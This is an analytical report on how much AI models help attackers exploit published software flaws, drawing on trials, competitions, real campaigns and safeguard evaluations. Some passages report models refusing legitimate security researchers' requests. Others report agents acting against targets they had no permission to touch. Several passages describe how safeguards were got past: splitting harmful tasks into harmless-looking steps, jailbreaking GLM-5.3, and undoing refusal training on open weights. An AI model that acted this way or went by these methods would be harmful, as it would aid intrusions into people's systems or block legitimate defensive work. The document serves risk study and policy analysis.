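Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 percent of those, or about one in five of the whole AI group, had to follow up three or more times. An attacker using a model that refused fewer requests might have gained more.

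### Could the trial have detected an 18-point gain?

Whether an 18-point difference is significant depends on how many novices there were and how many succeeded without AI. RAND's summary of the trial gives neither number, but there were 157 participants in total, so each group had at most about 78 novices. If half the participants were novices, each group had about 39, and if a third were, about 26.

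The table shows the smallest difference that would be significant under the standard-error formula, assuming a true uplift of 18 points from each of two possible starting rates.

| Novices per group | Difference needed if 10% succeed without AI | Difference needed if 40% succeed without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 21 points | 27 points |
| 39 | 17 points | 22 points |
| 78 | 12 points | 16 points |

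With 39 novices per group, an observed uplift of 18 points would be barely statistically significant at the lower starting rate and not significant at the higher one. The trial would have had about a 35 to 55 percent chance of detecting a true uplift of that size. For an 80 percent chance, it would have needed 70 to 120 novices in each group, which ranges from about the size of the whole trial to well beyond it.

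The result therefore doesn't rule out uplift. If 40 percent of novices succeeded without AI and there were 39 per group, the data would fit anything from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 40. A gain near the top of that range would matter a great deal. The harder chains provide even less evidence about uplift, because almost everyone failed them.

The result doesn't establish an 18-point gain either. The trial compared several chains, skill levels and measures, so one fairly large difference could easily appear by chance. The evidence for novices' apparent advantage over technical participants is even weaker. The gap between the two uncertain estimates is 13 points, which is about one standard error with groups of 39.

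### Novices with AI-written code

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller study by Che, Poveda and colleagues, focused on the people with the most to gain. It was presented at a workshop of the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. The study used eight tasks that a "script kiddie", an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's tools, might try, and divided each into steps. In 101 attempts by 38 novices, those with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet. The 95 percent range was 0.16 to 1.71 steps, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

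A second analysis, which compared the results task by task, estimated a 59 percent chance that a randomly chosen novice with AI-written code would do better than one without, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The range was 46 to 72 percent, so the result wasn't statistically significant, but eight tasks are few for such an analysis. Together the two analyses suggest a modest gain. However, a novice who gets one step further, from the second of five steps to the third, still has no usable attack.

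Che and colleagues also found that weaker participants benefited most. Among people who did tasks in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed 47 percent of the gap with the top performers on average. Some of that may be regression to the mean, since people who do badly once through bad luck tend to do better the next time anyway. But the RAND trial points in the same direction, so the pattern deserves more weight than it would from either study alone.

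The study also tested ten models without human participants. The models rarely refused a harmful task when it was split into harmless-looking steps, even though they identified the task as dangerous when asked about it separately. This may be why refusals slowed people in the RAND trial without necessarily stopping them.

### A competition with 1,078 teams

The training company Hack The Box held a competition with a larger sample in November 2025. According to the company's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision attempted at least one of the 36 challenges over 72 hours. Among the AI-assisted teams, 73 percent solved at least one challenge, compared with 46 percent of the human-only teams.

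The teams were not randomly assigned to these categories. Teams that entered with an AI agent had to connect it to the competition's system, so they may have been keener or better prepared than the average human team. Some human teams probably signed up out of curiosity, tried one challenge and left. With a thousand teams, a 27-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but differences between the entrants could account for much of it.

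The company gives two figures for the overall advantage of AI-assisted teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI-assisted teams solved 27 percent of the challenges and human teams solved 16 percent, a ratio of 1.7. The headline figure, which covers all active teams, is a ratio of 3.2. The company calculated it by averaging the ratios for each challenge, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that very few human teams solved.

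Suppose teams with AI solve one challenge 5 percent of the time and another 60 percent of the time, while teams without AI solve them 1 and 50 percent of the time. The success rate with AI is 5 times as high on the first challenge and 1.2 times as high on the second, which averages to 3.1. Yet the average team with AI solves only 1.27 times as many challenges.

The advantage fell to 1.69 times among the top 5 percent of teams. If that means the top 5 percent of each category, it covers only about six AI-assisted teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

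Sources disagree on whether AI made teams faster overall. Hack The Box reports that, among all teams that solved challenges, AI-assisted teams were 43 percent faster. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were marginally slower on average, and IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams. The sources agree that the best AI-assisted teams were several times faster than the best human teams.

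Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells training in using AI for security, and its briefing for security executives, subtitled "Stop Hiring Like It's 2025", recommends such training. This is a reason to prefer the 1.7 figure to the 3.2, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

### When the agent does the work

In June 2026, RAND published a follow-up that makes its own trial look out of date. Sperisen and colleagues gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, including those that almost nobody had completed in eight hours with a chatbot. Model fees for all the challenges totaled less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in the prompts and intervened only minimally, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

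No novices took part, so comparing the agent's results with the trial's doesn't measure human uplift. The researchers knew how the challenges worked and could tell a stalled program from a slow one, which a beginner might not. At least one run also had a head start, because the agent used progress that a different model had left on the target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about systems whose owners haven't fully cleaned up after a break-in.

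A novice using a chatbot still has to explain the problem, choose among suggestions, run the commands and notice when something has gone wrong, so the outcome depends on the novice's skill as well as the model's. An agent that can do all of this removes the need for that skill. If the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time no matter who starts it, the uplift is 90 percentage points for a novice who would always have failed and 5 for a specialist who would have succeeded 85 percent of the time.

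The number of capable attackers would then depend less on how many people have the training and more on how many have a motive, a little money and access to the model. More money might also buy better results. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated networks and found that each doubling of the computing used brought a roughly similar improvement in performance, with no plateau. An operator can buy more computing without knowing anything about security.

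People working with AI can even do worse than AI alone. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 participants in a 24-hour university competition with 17 new challenges. All of them had an AI assistant, so the study can't measure how much the AI helped, but the researchers also ran agents on the same challenges without human help. The best agent, which cost $96 in model fees, would have come second overall.

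Poor prompts often held participants back. Beginners left out necessary details, and some kept repeating a question in the hope of a better answer. Some people who knew little about security but had experience with AI reached competitive scores, while people with moderate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. Tang and colleagues also describe a few beginners who used the assistant to learn the concepts they were missing and then solved problems they couldn't otherwise have approached. Most of these differences matter less when an agent writes its own prompts.

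Sperisen and colleagues conclude that novices can probably exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if not already. This conclusion goes further than their data. A practice challenge always contains an exploitable flaw, nobody is defending the target, and retrieving the hidden string proves success. A novice attacking a real company has none of these advantages, and may not notice if the agent has attacked a stand-in it built itself, as agents often did in *ReproBench*. Sperisen and colleagues recognise part of this problem and call for tests with active defenders.

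### What people still add

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the newest trial, used a harder and less structured task. The researchers matched 40 people into 20 pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. One randomly chosen member of each pair got AI. Everyone then had eight hours to attack their own copy of a simulated network and report whatever they found, and experts scored the findings by severity. The AI was Claude Code running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it seldom refused to help with authorised testing.

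| | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 27 | 66 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Took actions outside the permitted targets | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI scored higher. Only 15 percent of people without AI reached the internal network, compared with 65 percent of those with it. This 50-point difference was statistically significant, since the threshold with 20 people per group was about 27 points.

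The highest individual score, 158, came from someone working without AI, while the best person with AI scored 135. The group without AI also made 16 findings that nobody in the AI group made, 11 of them serious.

Yu and colleagues argue that people and AI together got further than either alone, because the agent by itself found many flaws in the outer network but never reached an internal machine. Their comparison with people working alone is solid, but they ran the agent alone only once. Seven of the 20 people with AI also failed to get inside, and if the agent's true chance of getting in were the same 65 percent, a single run would still fail about a third of the time. Running the agent twenty times would have settled the question for a small fraction of what the human trial cost.

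The recordings show that people intervened 1,131 times. About half the time, they told the agent what to do next, such as which machine to try or how to get past an obstacle. The largest share of interventions came after the first break-in, when the attacker has to decide where to go next. Some of this help may have required judgement that an agent lacks, although a stronger model might have needed less of it.

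The AI group also took 505 actions against targets it had no permission to attack, compared with 8 in the other group. Four people accounted for 87 percent of the AI group's actions against these targets. Criminals don't have to worry about permission, but unnecessary scans and attempted attacks give defenders more chances to notice an intrusion.

It isn't clear why this trial found so much more uplift than RAND's, but several differences could matter. The participants probably had more relevant experience, since all 40 broke into the outer network. They also used an agent instead of a chatbot, the model was newer and refused less, and they could earn points without completing a full attack. The agent is the most relevant difference, because most practitioners may no longer work mainly through chatbots. In Yu and colleagues' survey of 167 people with testing experience, only 9 percent of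 those who used AI relied mainly on a chat interface. The survey circulated in security communities and among peers, so it may overrepresent heavy AI users.

### The trial nobody has run

All of these studies used practice challenges or simulated networks, and none randomised access to a research paper, so they can't show whether AI makes a new paper more dangerous.

A trial to measure how much AI helps people use a published paper would need four groups, given AI only, the paper only, both, or neither. Everyone would get the same target, deadline and general background material. The groups without the paper should still have whatever would be public without it, such as a CVE entry and a short advisory. They could also get an older paper of similar length on a related subject, so that any difference comes from the new paper's content and not from the encouragement of having something to read.

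The paper would have to be new to the model. It could be one that a conference has accepted but not yet published, on a flaw the vendor has already fixed. The researchers would need to block web access or supply a frozen copy of the web, because the groups without the paper might otherwise find a talk or blog post about it. They would run everything on isolated machines and keep any working exploits private until users had installed the fix.

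For a difficult paper, competent programmers with no experience of writing exploits would be more informative participants than complete beginners, who might fail in all four groups. The programmers might succeed with both the paper and a model but not with either alone. The researchers should use an independent test on the target to determine who succeeded. They should also record time and cost, in case AI mainly makes success faster or less expensive.

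The main result is whether the paper helps people more when they have AI. In the invented figures used earlier for a moderate model, the paper adds 40 points with AI and 8 points without it, a difference of 32. Detecting that difference with 80 percent power would take about 31 people in each of the four groups, or 124 in all, which is fewer than RAND recruited. If the paper added only 23 points with AI, the difference would be 15 and the trial would need about 500 people.

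A stronger model could make the trial harder to run. In the same example, the strong model succeeds 40 percent of the time without the paper and 50 percent with it. Just detecting that 10-point effect would take about 385 people in each of the two groups with AI.

A trial would need more than one paper, however many people took part. Papers differ in how much they explain, how hard the attack is and whether they come with code, so a trial of a single paper would mostly measure how dangerous that paper is. Each participant could work on several papers, some with AI and some without, in random order, and the trial should include papers with and without released code. Separate groups of defenders could use the same papers to write detection rules or check fixes, because results for attackers alone can't show how much defenders would lose if a paper were withheld.

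Vaccaro and colleagues' advice to test AI alone as well as people applies here too. Before recruiting anyone, researchers could run agents with and without dozens of new papers to see which papers make a difference. That would be a sensible place to start, and if agents do as well without a person as with one, these tests might also answer most of the question.

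## What do real attacks show?

The best real-world evidence would be a record of an attacker giving published material to a model, the model turning it into a working tool, and the attacker using that tool to break into other people's computers. Attackers rarely leave such records. Most accounts show only that somebody used AI, or only that attacks began soon after a text came out, as with the probe that Madhavapeddy noticed ten minutes after a proposed fix. In one 2026 campaign, however, the attacker left working notes and files covering almost every step on a publicly accessible server.

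### Four hours from advisory to break-in

PaperCut makes printer management software, and many of its customers are schools and universities. On August 27, 2026, it published an advisory and emergency patches for two flaws that together let an outsider run code on a PaperCut server. Somebody was already exploiting them, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. On August 31, an attacker who probably speaks Russian began work on the flaws in an empty workspace. GreyNoise, a security company that observes attackers through a network of sensors, had been following one of the attacker's addresses since July and reconstructed what happened.

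| Time since the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Attacker downloads the advisory and the old and new versions of PaperCut, then searches for public exploits |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | Comparison of the two versions, and first exploits |
| 1 hour 50 minutes | Practice network with a vulnerable server |
| 3 hours 55 minutes | First break-in at a real organisation |
| About 6 hours | Full control of that organisation's Windows network |
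| About 18 hours | Start of the mass campaign |
| 49 hours | Last recorded break-in |

The attacker ran hundreds of agents in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When the mass campaign started, the agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. In total they broke into at least 440 servers in 48 countries, and GreyNoise identified 395 of the organisations that ran the servers.

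No other public case ties AI to published material this directly. A second account of the case, Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, draws on the files from the attacker's open server. The files document a comparison of patched and unpatched versions, a test in the practice network, and then a tool for use on many targets. The laboratory studies of patches followed the same steps, and the speed is in line with their results.

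The case is weaker evidence of how much the model added, because nobody knows how long this attacker would have needed without it. Even in 2008, specialists could sometimes exploit a major new flaw within a day. SANS Internet Storm Center's *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026* (2026) noted that a proposed PaperCut module for Metasploit was also public by September 1, the day of the mass campaign. An attacker without AI could probably have waited a day or so and used an exploit someone else had written. This attacker looked for public exploits at the start, so other people's code may also have helped.

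These flaws were also relatively easy to exploit. One let an outsider change PaperCut's settings without logging in, and the other let an attacker run code through a database setting. Neither required corrupting memory, the step where AI agents most often got stuck in laboratory tests.

The model probably saved more work after the exploit existed. Blackpoint Cyber concludes that AI mainly reduced the human effort of running the campaign, and that the underlying techniques were familiar. The agents kept notes on what had worked, what had failed and what to try next, so that a later session could carry on. One file grouped 291 failed targets by cause of failure. The software could work on 200 targets at once and return to the unfinished ones up to 100 times. A patient person could write such a system without AI, but would have to fix it each time a real network behaved differently from the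 practice network.

The attack became less effective after the first step. The agents collected login details from 280 of the 440 servers and deeper system or network secrets from 147, but gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations. GreyNoise attributes some of this drop to the attacker not following up on every break-in, so 12 out of 440 doesn't show how often the agents tried and failed. A web firewall blocked the attack on at least one target.

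The attacker was probably experienced. They had attacked several other products since July, kept a library of public hacking tools, and reused a list from earlier campaigns of 28 countries to avoid. The agents didn't follow the list reliably, and GreyNoise's table has 20 victims in those countries, including one in China. The PaperCut case is good evidence that AI can make an experienced criminal faster, but it doesn't show whether a novice could have done the same.

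### What AI developers can see

Developers are better placed to notice beginners, because they can read what customers ask their models to do. One of the clearest examples, from a threat report Anthropic published in August 2025, is a criminal in the UK who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and who, in Anthropic's judgement, could not have built or repaired its main components without Claude. The encryption and the methods for avoiding security software were already publicly documented. If Anthropic is right, this person went from being unable to use published techniques to selling products based on them. But Anthropic saw only the conversations with Claude, and the seller might have managed without Claude by copying code or paying a programmer.

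The cases in Google's May 2026 report involve more capable groups. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes how APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse vulnerabilities and check proof-of-concept exploits. Google believes the resulting arsenal would be impractical to manage without AI. The patch experiments similarly suggested that a model lets skilled people work through many flaws instead of a few. A Chinese-linked group got Gemini to research router flaws by having it play an expert. The prompts show what these groups were trying to do, but not how many of the exploits worked on a victim.

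Low-skilled attackers can also use AI without published security research. In early 2026, a small group, or possibly one person, used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in about five weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026). Amazon, which investigated the case, thought that doing this without AI would have taken a larger and more skilled team. AI seems to have helped the attackers substantially, but they relied on simple passwords and accounts without a second login step, so withholding vulnerability reports would not have helped prevent the attacks.

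### A zero-day exploit with an invented severity score

Another case in the same Google report received much more attention. A criminal group planned a mass attack on a popular open-source administration tool, using a flaw its developers didn't know about. Google told the vendor, which fixed the flaw before the campaign could begin.

Google was highly confident that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The script had textbook formatting, detailed help menus and comments like those in programming tutorials, and it included a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google said the model was not Gemini.

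These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google also points to the type of flaw, a logic error in which a developer had written an assumption about whom to trust into the program. Language models are good at spotting such errors and conventional scanners are not, so a model may plausibly have found this one, although people find logic errors too.

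The exploit was also of limited use. It bypassed the second login step, so an attacker still needed a valid username and password (Help Net Security, *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*, 2026). According to SiliconANGLE, mistakes in the criminals' implementation probably also interfered with its use. A more careful group might have caught those mistakes before Google did.

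The case is less relevant to the risk of publishing than its fame suggests, because nobody had published anything about this flaw and the model had no advisory or patch to work from. If attackers can find zero-days this way, withholding details of known flaws protects users less than it used to.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Many websites run on PHP, a programming language. In October 2026, details of two serious flaws in it, together known as PHP2Shell, leaked before the planned release of the fixes. CBS News covered them in *What to know about the PHP bug affecting 70% of the world's websites*. Unlike the PaperCut flaws, the PHP2Shell flaws were memory errors.

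AI certainly helped the defenders. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reports that the bugs had been in PHP's code for years. In August, an audit paid for by OpenAI used a model to show that they were exploitable in practice. Cross (2026), in *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that researchers at the security company Wiz, who helped disclose the bugs, said leading models had made it substantially easier to build a working exploit.

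None of these accounts traces an attacker's exploit to a model, though some of the attackers probably used AI too. Amazon recorded the first attempt on October 17, four days before the fixes, on one of its honeypots (decoy systems set up to be attacked). It doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaw. The attacker might have had access to the leak, or found the flaw independently, with or without AI. Amazon suspects that several groups were active before the release, but can't tell whether any of the early attempts would have worked on a real system.

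Publication had a clearer effect. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and millions by the end of the day. New proof-of-concept exploits appeared within hours of the patch, and attackers tried them on Amazon's decoys almost immediately.

Very few of these attempts seem to have succeeded. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 exploitation attempts in the first week and two confirmed successes, both from the same address. Many of the attempts may have reached decoys that weren't vulnerable, so these counts don't give a success rate. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* quotes Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr, who answered "a firm 'No'" on October 26 when asked whether reliable, indiscriminate exploitation was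 happening. The research group Unit 42 had blamed the flaws for an attack on a European government agency but withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how the attackers got in.

A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys, on a server set up to make exploitation easy. The security firm Trail of Bits said it had built, but not published, an exploit that worked on ordinary configurations. Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that a China-linked group had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries. So a capable group could use the flaws by then, though most of those sending exploit traffic apparently couldn't.

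Anyone online could read about PHP2Shell and use a model, but a week of attacks led to far fewer known victims than one attacker reached through PaperCut in two days. The most likely explanation is the type of flaw. An exploit for a memory error may depend on how each server is configured, and agents in the laboratory also struggled with such exploits. The comparison is imperfect because defenders rushed to patch PHP and attackers may have hidden other successes.

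An older case shows that publishing a PoC can start a wave of attacks on its own. Adobe fixed a serious flaw in its online shop software Magento on September 9, 2025. Activity rose dramatically after someone published a PoC on October 22, according to the internet company Akamai. Many attackers apparently waited six weeks for that code instead of working from the patch. The PaperCut attacker started working from the patch after four days. This difference would be expected if models made patches easier to use, but two cases with different software can't establish a trend.

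### More flaws, and more attacks on them

Statistics on large numbers of flaws depend less on which cases are chosen, but they give little information about how any attacker worked. The most recent large analysis, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast flaws are discovered and exploited.

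Some of its figures appear in *Google*, a news report by Greig (2026). Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. In those eight months, attackers exploited 141 of the newly disclosed flaws, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by roughly two thirds, from about 11 to about 18. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) puts the growth in exploitation at almost 100 percent, probably because it uses a different comparison.

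Google attributes the rise in exploitation to rapid attacks using selected high-risk flaws rather than to a large number of new zero-days. That is consistent with attackers using models to read patches, but Google's analyst Kelli Vanderlee said only that it was "possible" that attackers found it easier or more efficient to have AI analyse patches, advisories and PoCs than to look for zero-days. The analysis establishes that exploitation rose, and AI is one possible cause.

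Another possible explanation is that attackers have more flaws to choose from. If they exploit a fairly constant share of disclosed flaws, doubling the number of disclosures will eventually double the number exploited, even if no attacker uses AI. The additional flaws may also be more useful to attackers. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that about half of the flaws AI discovered allow remote code execution. If this explanation is right, AI would still have contributed to the rise, but through the people who use it to find and report flaws.

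So far, attackers don't seem to prefer the flaws that AI finds. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited about 1 percent of these flaws by July 2026, according to VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation. The share for all flaws disclosed in 2025 was also about 1 percent. The figure for AI-discovered flaws may still rise, because newer flaws have had less time to attract attackers. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was, for now, more useful for vulnerability research than for exploitation.

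The low share also suggests a limit on how much attackers gain when exploits become easier to write. If attackers ignore about 99 of every 100 disclosed flaws, the difficulty of writing exploits may be only one of the reasons. Many flaws affect software that few people use, or give an attacker nothing useful. A model that could exploit every disclosed flaw would therefore increase the number of attacks by much less than a hundredfold.

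### Why time-to-exploit figures disagree

People who argue that AI is speeding up attacks often cite the time to exploit, the interval between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use in an attack. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures this from the release of the patch. The average it reports fell from 63 days for 2018 and 2019 to 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and to 5 days for 2023.

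Most of that fall happened before language models could have caused it. GPT-4, the only model that succeeded in Fang and colleagues' test, came out in March 2023. Something else, such as better-organised criminal groups or more zero-days in the sample, must have halved the average by 2022. AI may have contributed to more recent changes.

VulnCheck found that attackers exploited 884 flaws in 2025, nearly a third of them on or before the day of disclosure, up from about a quarter in 2024, according to an article reposted on longform.social. Google counted only 127 exploited flaws for the same year and, in a separate review by its Threat Intelligence Group, 90 zero-days. If those 90 are among the 127, attackers exploited about 70 percent of the 127 before a patch was available.

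The companies track different things. VulnCheck's much longer list probably includes many older and minor flaws that Google leaves out. Google also counts zero-days by patch date, while VulnCheck's figure uses the disclosure date, and the two dates can differ.

Average times to exploit are especially sensitive to zero-days, which count as negative times because attackers exploit them before the patch. If attackers exploit seven flaws 30 days after the patch and three flaws 60 days before it, the average is 3 days. If one of the seven had instead been exploited 60 days before its patch, the average would be minus 6 days, even though nobody had become faster at turning patches into exploits. Testing whether AI helps people use patches would require looking separately at N-days, the flaws first exploited after a patch.

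The number of zero-days doesn't show a clear AI effect either. SafeBreach's *AI & The Vulnerability Lifecycle* (2026) gives yearly totals of 84, 80, 98, 76 and 90 from 2021 to 2025 and describes the latest figure as a rebound rather than a surge.

Even for a single flaw, the result depends on who is monitoring and what counts as exploitation. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), which reports on another set of decoys, gives a third date for the first attempt to exploit PHP2Shell.

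| What counts as first exploitation | Date in October 2026 | Time relative to the fix |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt seen by Amazon | 17 | 4 days before |
| First attempt seen by OffSeq | 20 | About 16 hours before |
| First related activity seen by GreyNoise | 21 | About 5 hours before |
| First successful attack on a GreyNoise sensor | 28 | Almost 7 days after |

A database that used Amazon's date would list PHP2Shell as a zero-day, while one that used the date of the first confirmed success might list it as an N-day that took a week to exploit. More sensors also tend to detect earlier attempts, so the time to exploitation can appear to shrink because companies are watching more closely.

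Recent years also look faster because their averages leave out the slowest cases. An attacker may first use a flaw from 2026 in 2028, and until then the flaw won't appear in the statistics. Even so, *SoK* found no noticeable speedup when it compared years. But a few fast campaigns like the one against PaperCut could do a lot of damage without changing the yearly figures much.

### Faster and cheaper, but not new

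The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees many incidents that never become public. On November 24, 2026, it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. In the agency's view, the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

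This closely matches the PaperCut campaign, which used a DeepSeek model, familiar techniques and repeated attempts. It also supports RAND's warning, made after its trial with novices, that companies should expect more persistent attackers. The laboratory studies had mostly measured whether a model could build an exploit at all, but in real attacks much of the gain seems to come from a model's ability to keep working on hundreds of targets when a person might lose interest.

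The NCSC's finding is better evidence of an AI effect than the time-to-exploit averages are, because slow trends that predate language models can't easily explain a rise that began in September. But the finding doesn't show how much published research contributed. Familiar attacks can use known flaws from advisories or, as in the firewall case, weak passwords, and the two call for different responses.

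The agency can also count only attacks that someone noticed and recognised as AI-assisted. Clumsy automation is easier to recognise than the work of a skilled group that uses a model discreetly, so the count may miss the most capable users of AI.

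## How far do refusals, restricted access and filtered training data reduce uplift?

AI developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, let only approved customers use their strongest models, or leave attack material out of the training data. None of these controls requires anyone to stop publishing research. The attackers in the NCSC's account used cheap open models or bought illegally resold access to other models, and both make it harder for developers to control what people do with a model.

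An attacker will usually pick the best model they can get, so a control on one model reduces uplift only if the alternatives are worse. In the invented figures used earlier, 50 percent of attackers with the strong model succeed once the paper is public, compared with 45 percent of those with the moderate one. Limiting attackers to the moderate model would therefore remove only 5 points of uplift. If nobody had published the paper, the same restriction would cut their success rate from 40 to 5 percent. Controls on the strongest models may thus reduce uplift more for new attacks than for attacks based on published research.

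### What refusal rates measure

In early single-request tests for their Cisco study, Chen and colleagues found that o3 refused to write an exploit about 40 percent of the time. GPT-5 refused more than 82 percent of the time, which fits its low scores in the study. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused less than 10 percent of the time. They also cite BountyBench, where OpenAI's Codex CLI refused 11.2 percent of the time and the other agents never did.

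These rates depend partly on how strict each developer chooses to be. GPT-5.2 refused far less than the older GPT-5, so newer models aren't always stricter. The setting also matters, because a single request for an exploit is plainly about an attack, while most of an agent's steps, such as reading code or running a program, look like ordinary software work. Chen and colleagues caution that their rates don't carry over to agents. The rates also varied a little between runs, and the test conditions were not identical for all four models.

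A refusal rate doesn't show how often refusals stop an attack. If a model has a 10 percent chance of refusing each request, someone who makes 20 requests has an 88 percent chance of at least one refusal, but may still finish the job. Half of the AI users in the RAND trial met a refusal, which could happen even if the models answered most requests. To measure how much uplift refusals remove, researchers would have to compare similar groups using the same model, one with safeguards on and one with them off, and none of the trials so far did that.

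Refusals probably hinder beginners most, because a specialist can write the missing part themselves. A company that runs its own model can also monitor conversations and ban users, which affects skilled attackers too. These measures do little against people who download a model. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, monitoring and bans require control over access, and anyone who has the weights can often undo refusal training easily. Safeguards barely impeded AISI's tests of two open-weight models, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested Kimi K3 with AISI, found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits.

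Anthropic ran a more direct comparison. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated attackers got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same attempts never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and presumably builds its safeguards to withstand the methods it tests, so the comparison may overstate Claude's advantage. The government tests of other open models point in the same direction, though.

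### What refusals cost defenders

Every request refused in the Cisco tests came from security researchers. Chen and colleagues list refusals as a practical obstacle to their kind of work. Another is dependence on commercial services, which organisations with sensitive data or isolated networks may be unable to use. Strict refusals can also lead defenders to use the models that attackers prefer, as when Yu and colleagues chose a DeepSeek model for their trial.

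The owner of the document server may send exactly the same request to test it as an attacker would send to break into it. Suppose 98 of every 100 people who ask for an exploit have a legitimate reason. A model that refused 80 of the 100 at random would turn away about 78 defenders and one or two attackers. That might still be worthwhile if the attackers would do enormous damage, but it would be much better to know who is asking.

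### Who may use the strongest models

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic instead launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access for defensive work. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic expected other models to become able to build complete exploits and wanted to give defenders a head start. Project Glasswing's participants have found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

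The programme covers many vulnerabilities, but attackers can study each patch, so the programme helps most where updates arrive quickly.

Other programmes give verified defenders more help than ordinary customers get. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI also offers GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, which it made more permissive and more capable in June (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026).

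Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 to selected security partners for only two weeks of testing before it published the weights. In a report by Baptista and Chen, the company argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that these tools should not be left to a few providers of closed models. This is a reasonable objection to programmes like Glasswing, since a volunteer who maintains a widely used library may find it harder to get approved than a large company.

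Unlike refusals, restricted access can affect skilled criminals and state groups as much as beginners, because it denies them the model altogether. They could still steal or buy an approved organisation's login. Restricted access also makes no difference to attackers who only need a weaker model, like the one who used a DeepSeek model to break into hundreds of PaperCut servers.

### Moonshot's filtered model

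Of the three controls, only removing attack material from the training data is designed to keep working after someone downloads the model. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026, and published the model's weights in November. According to InternetUA's summary of a Reuters report (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training text and from the environments in which the model practised tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

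| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

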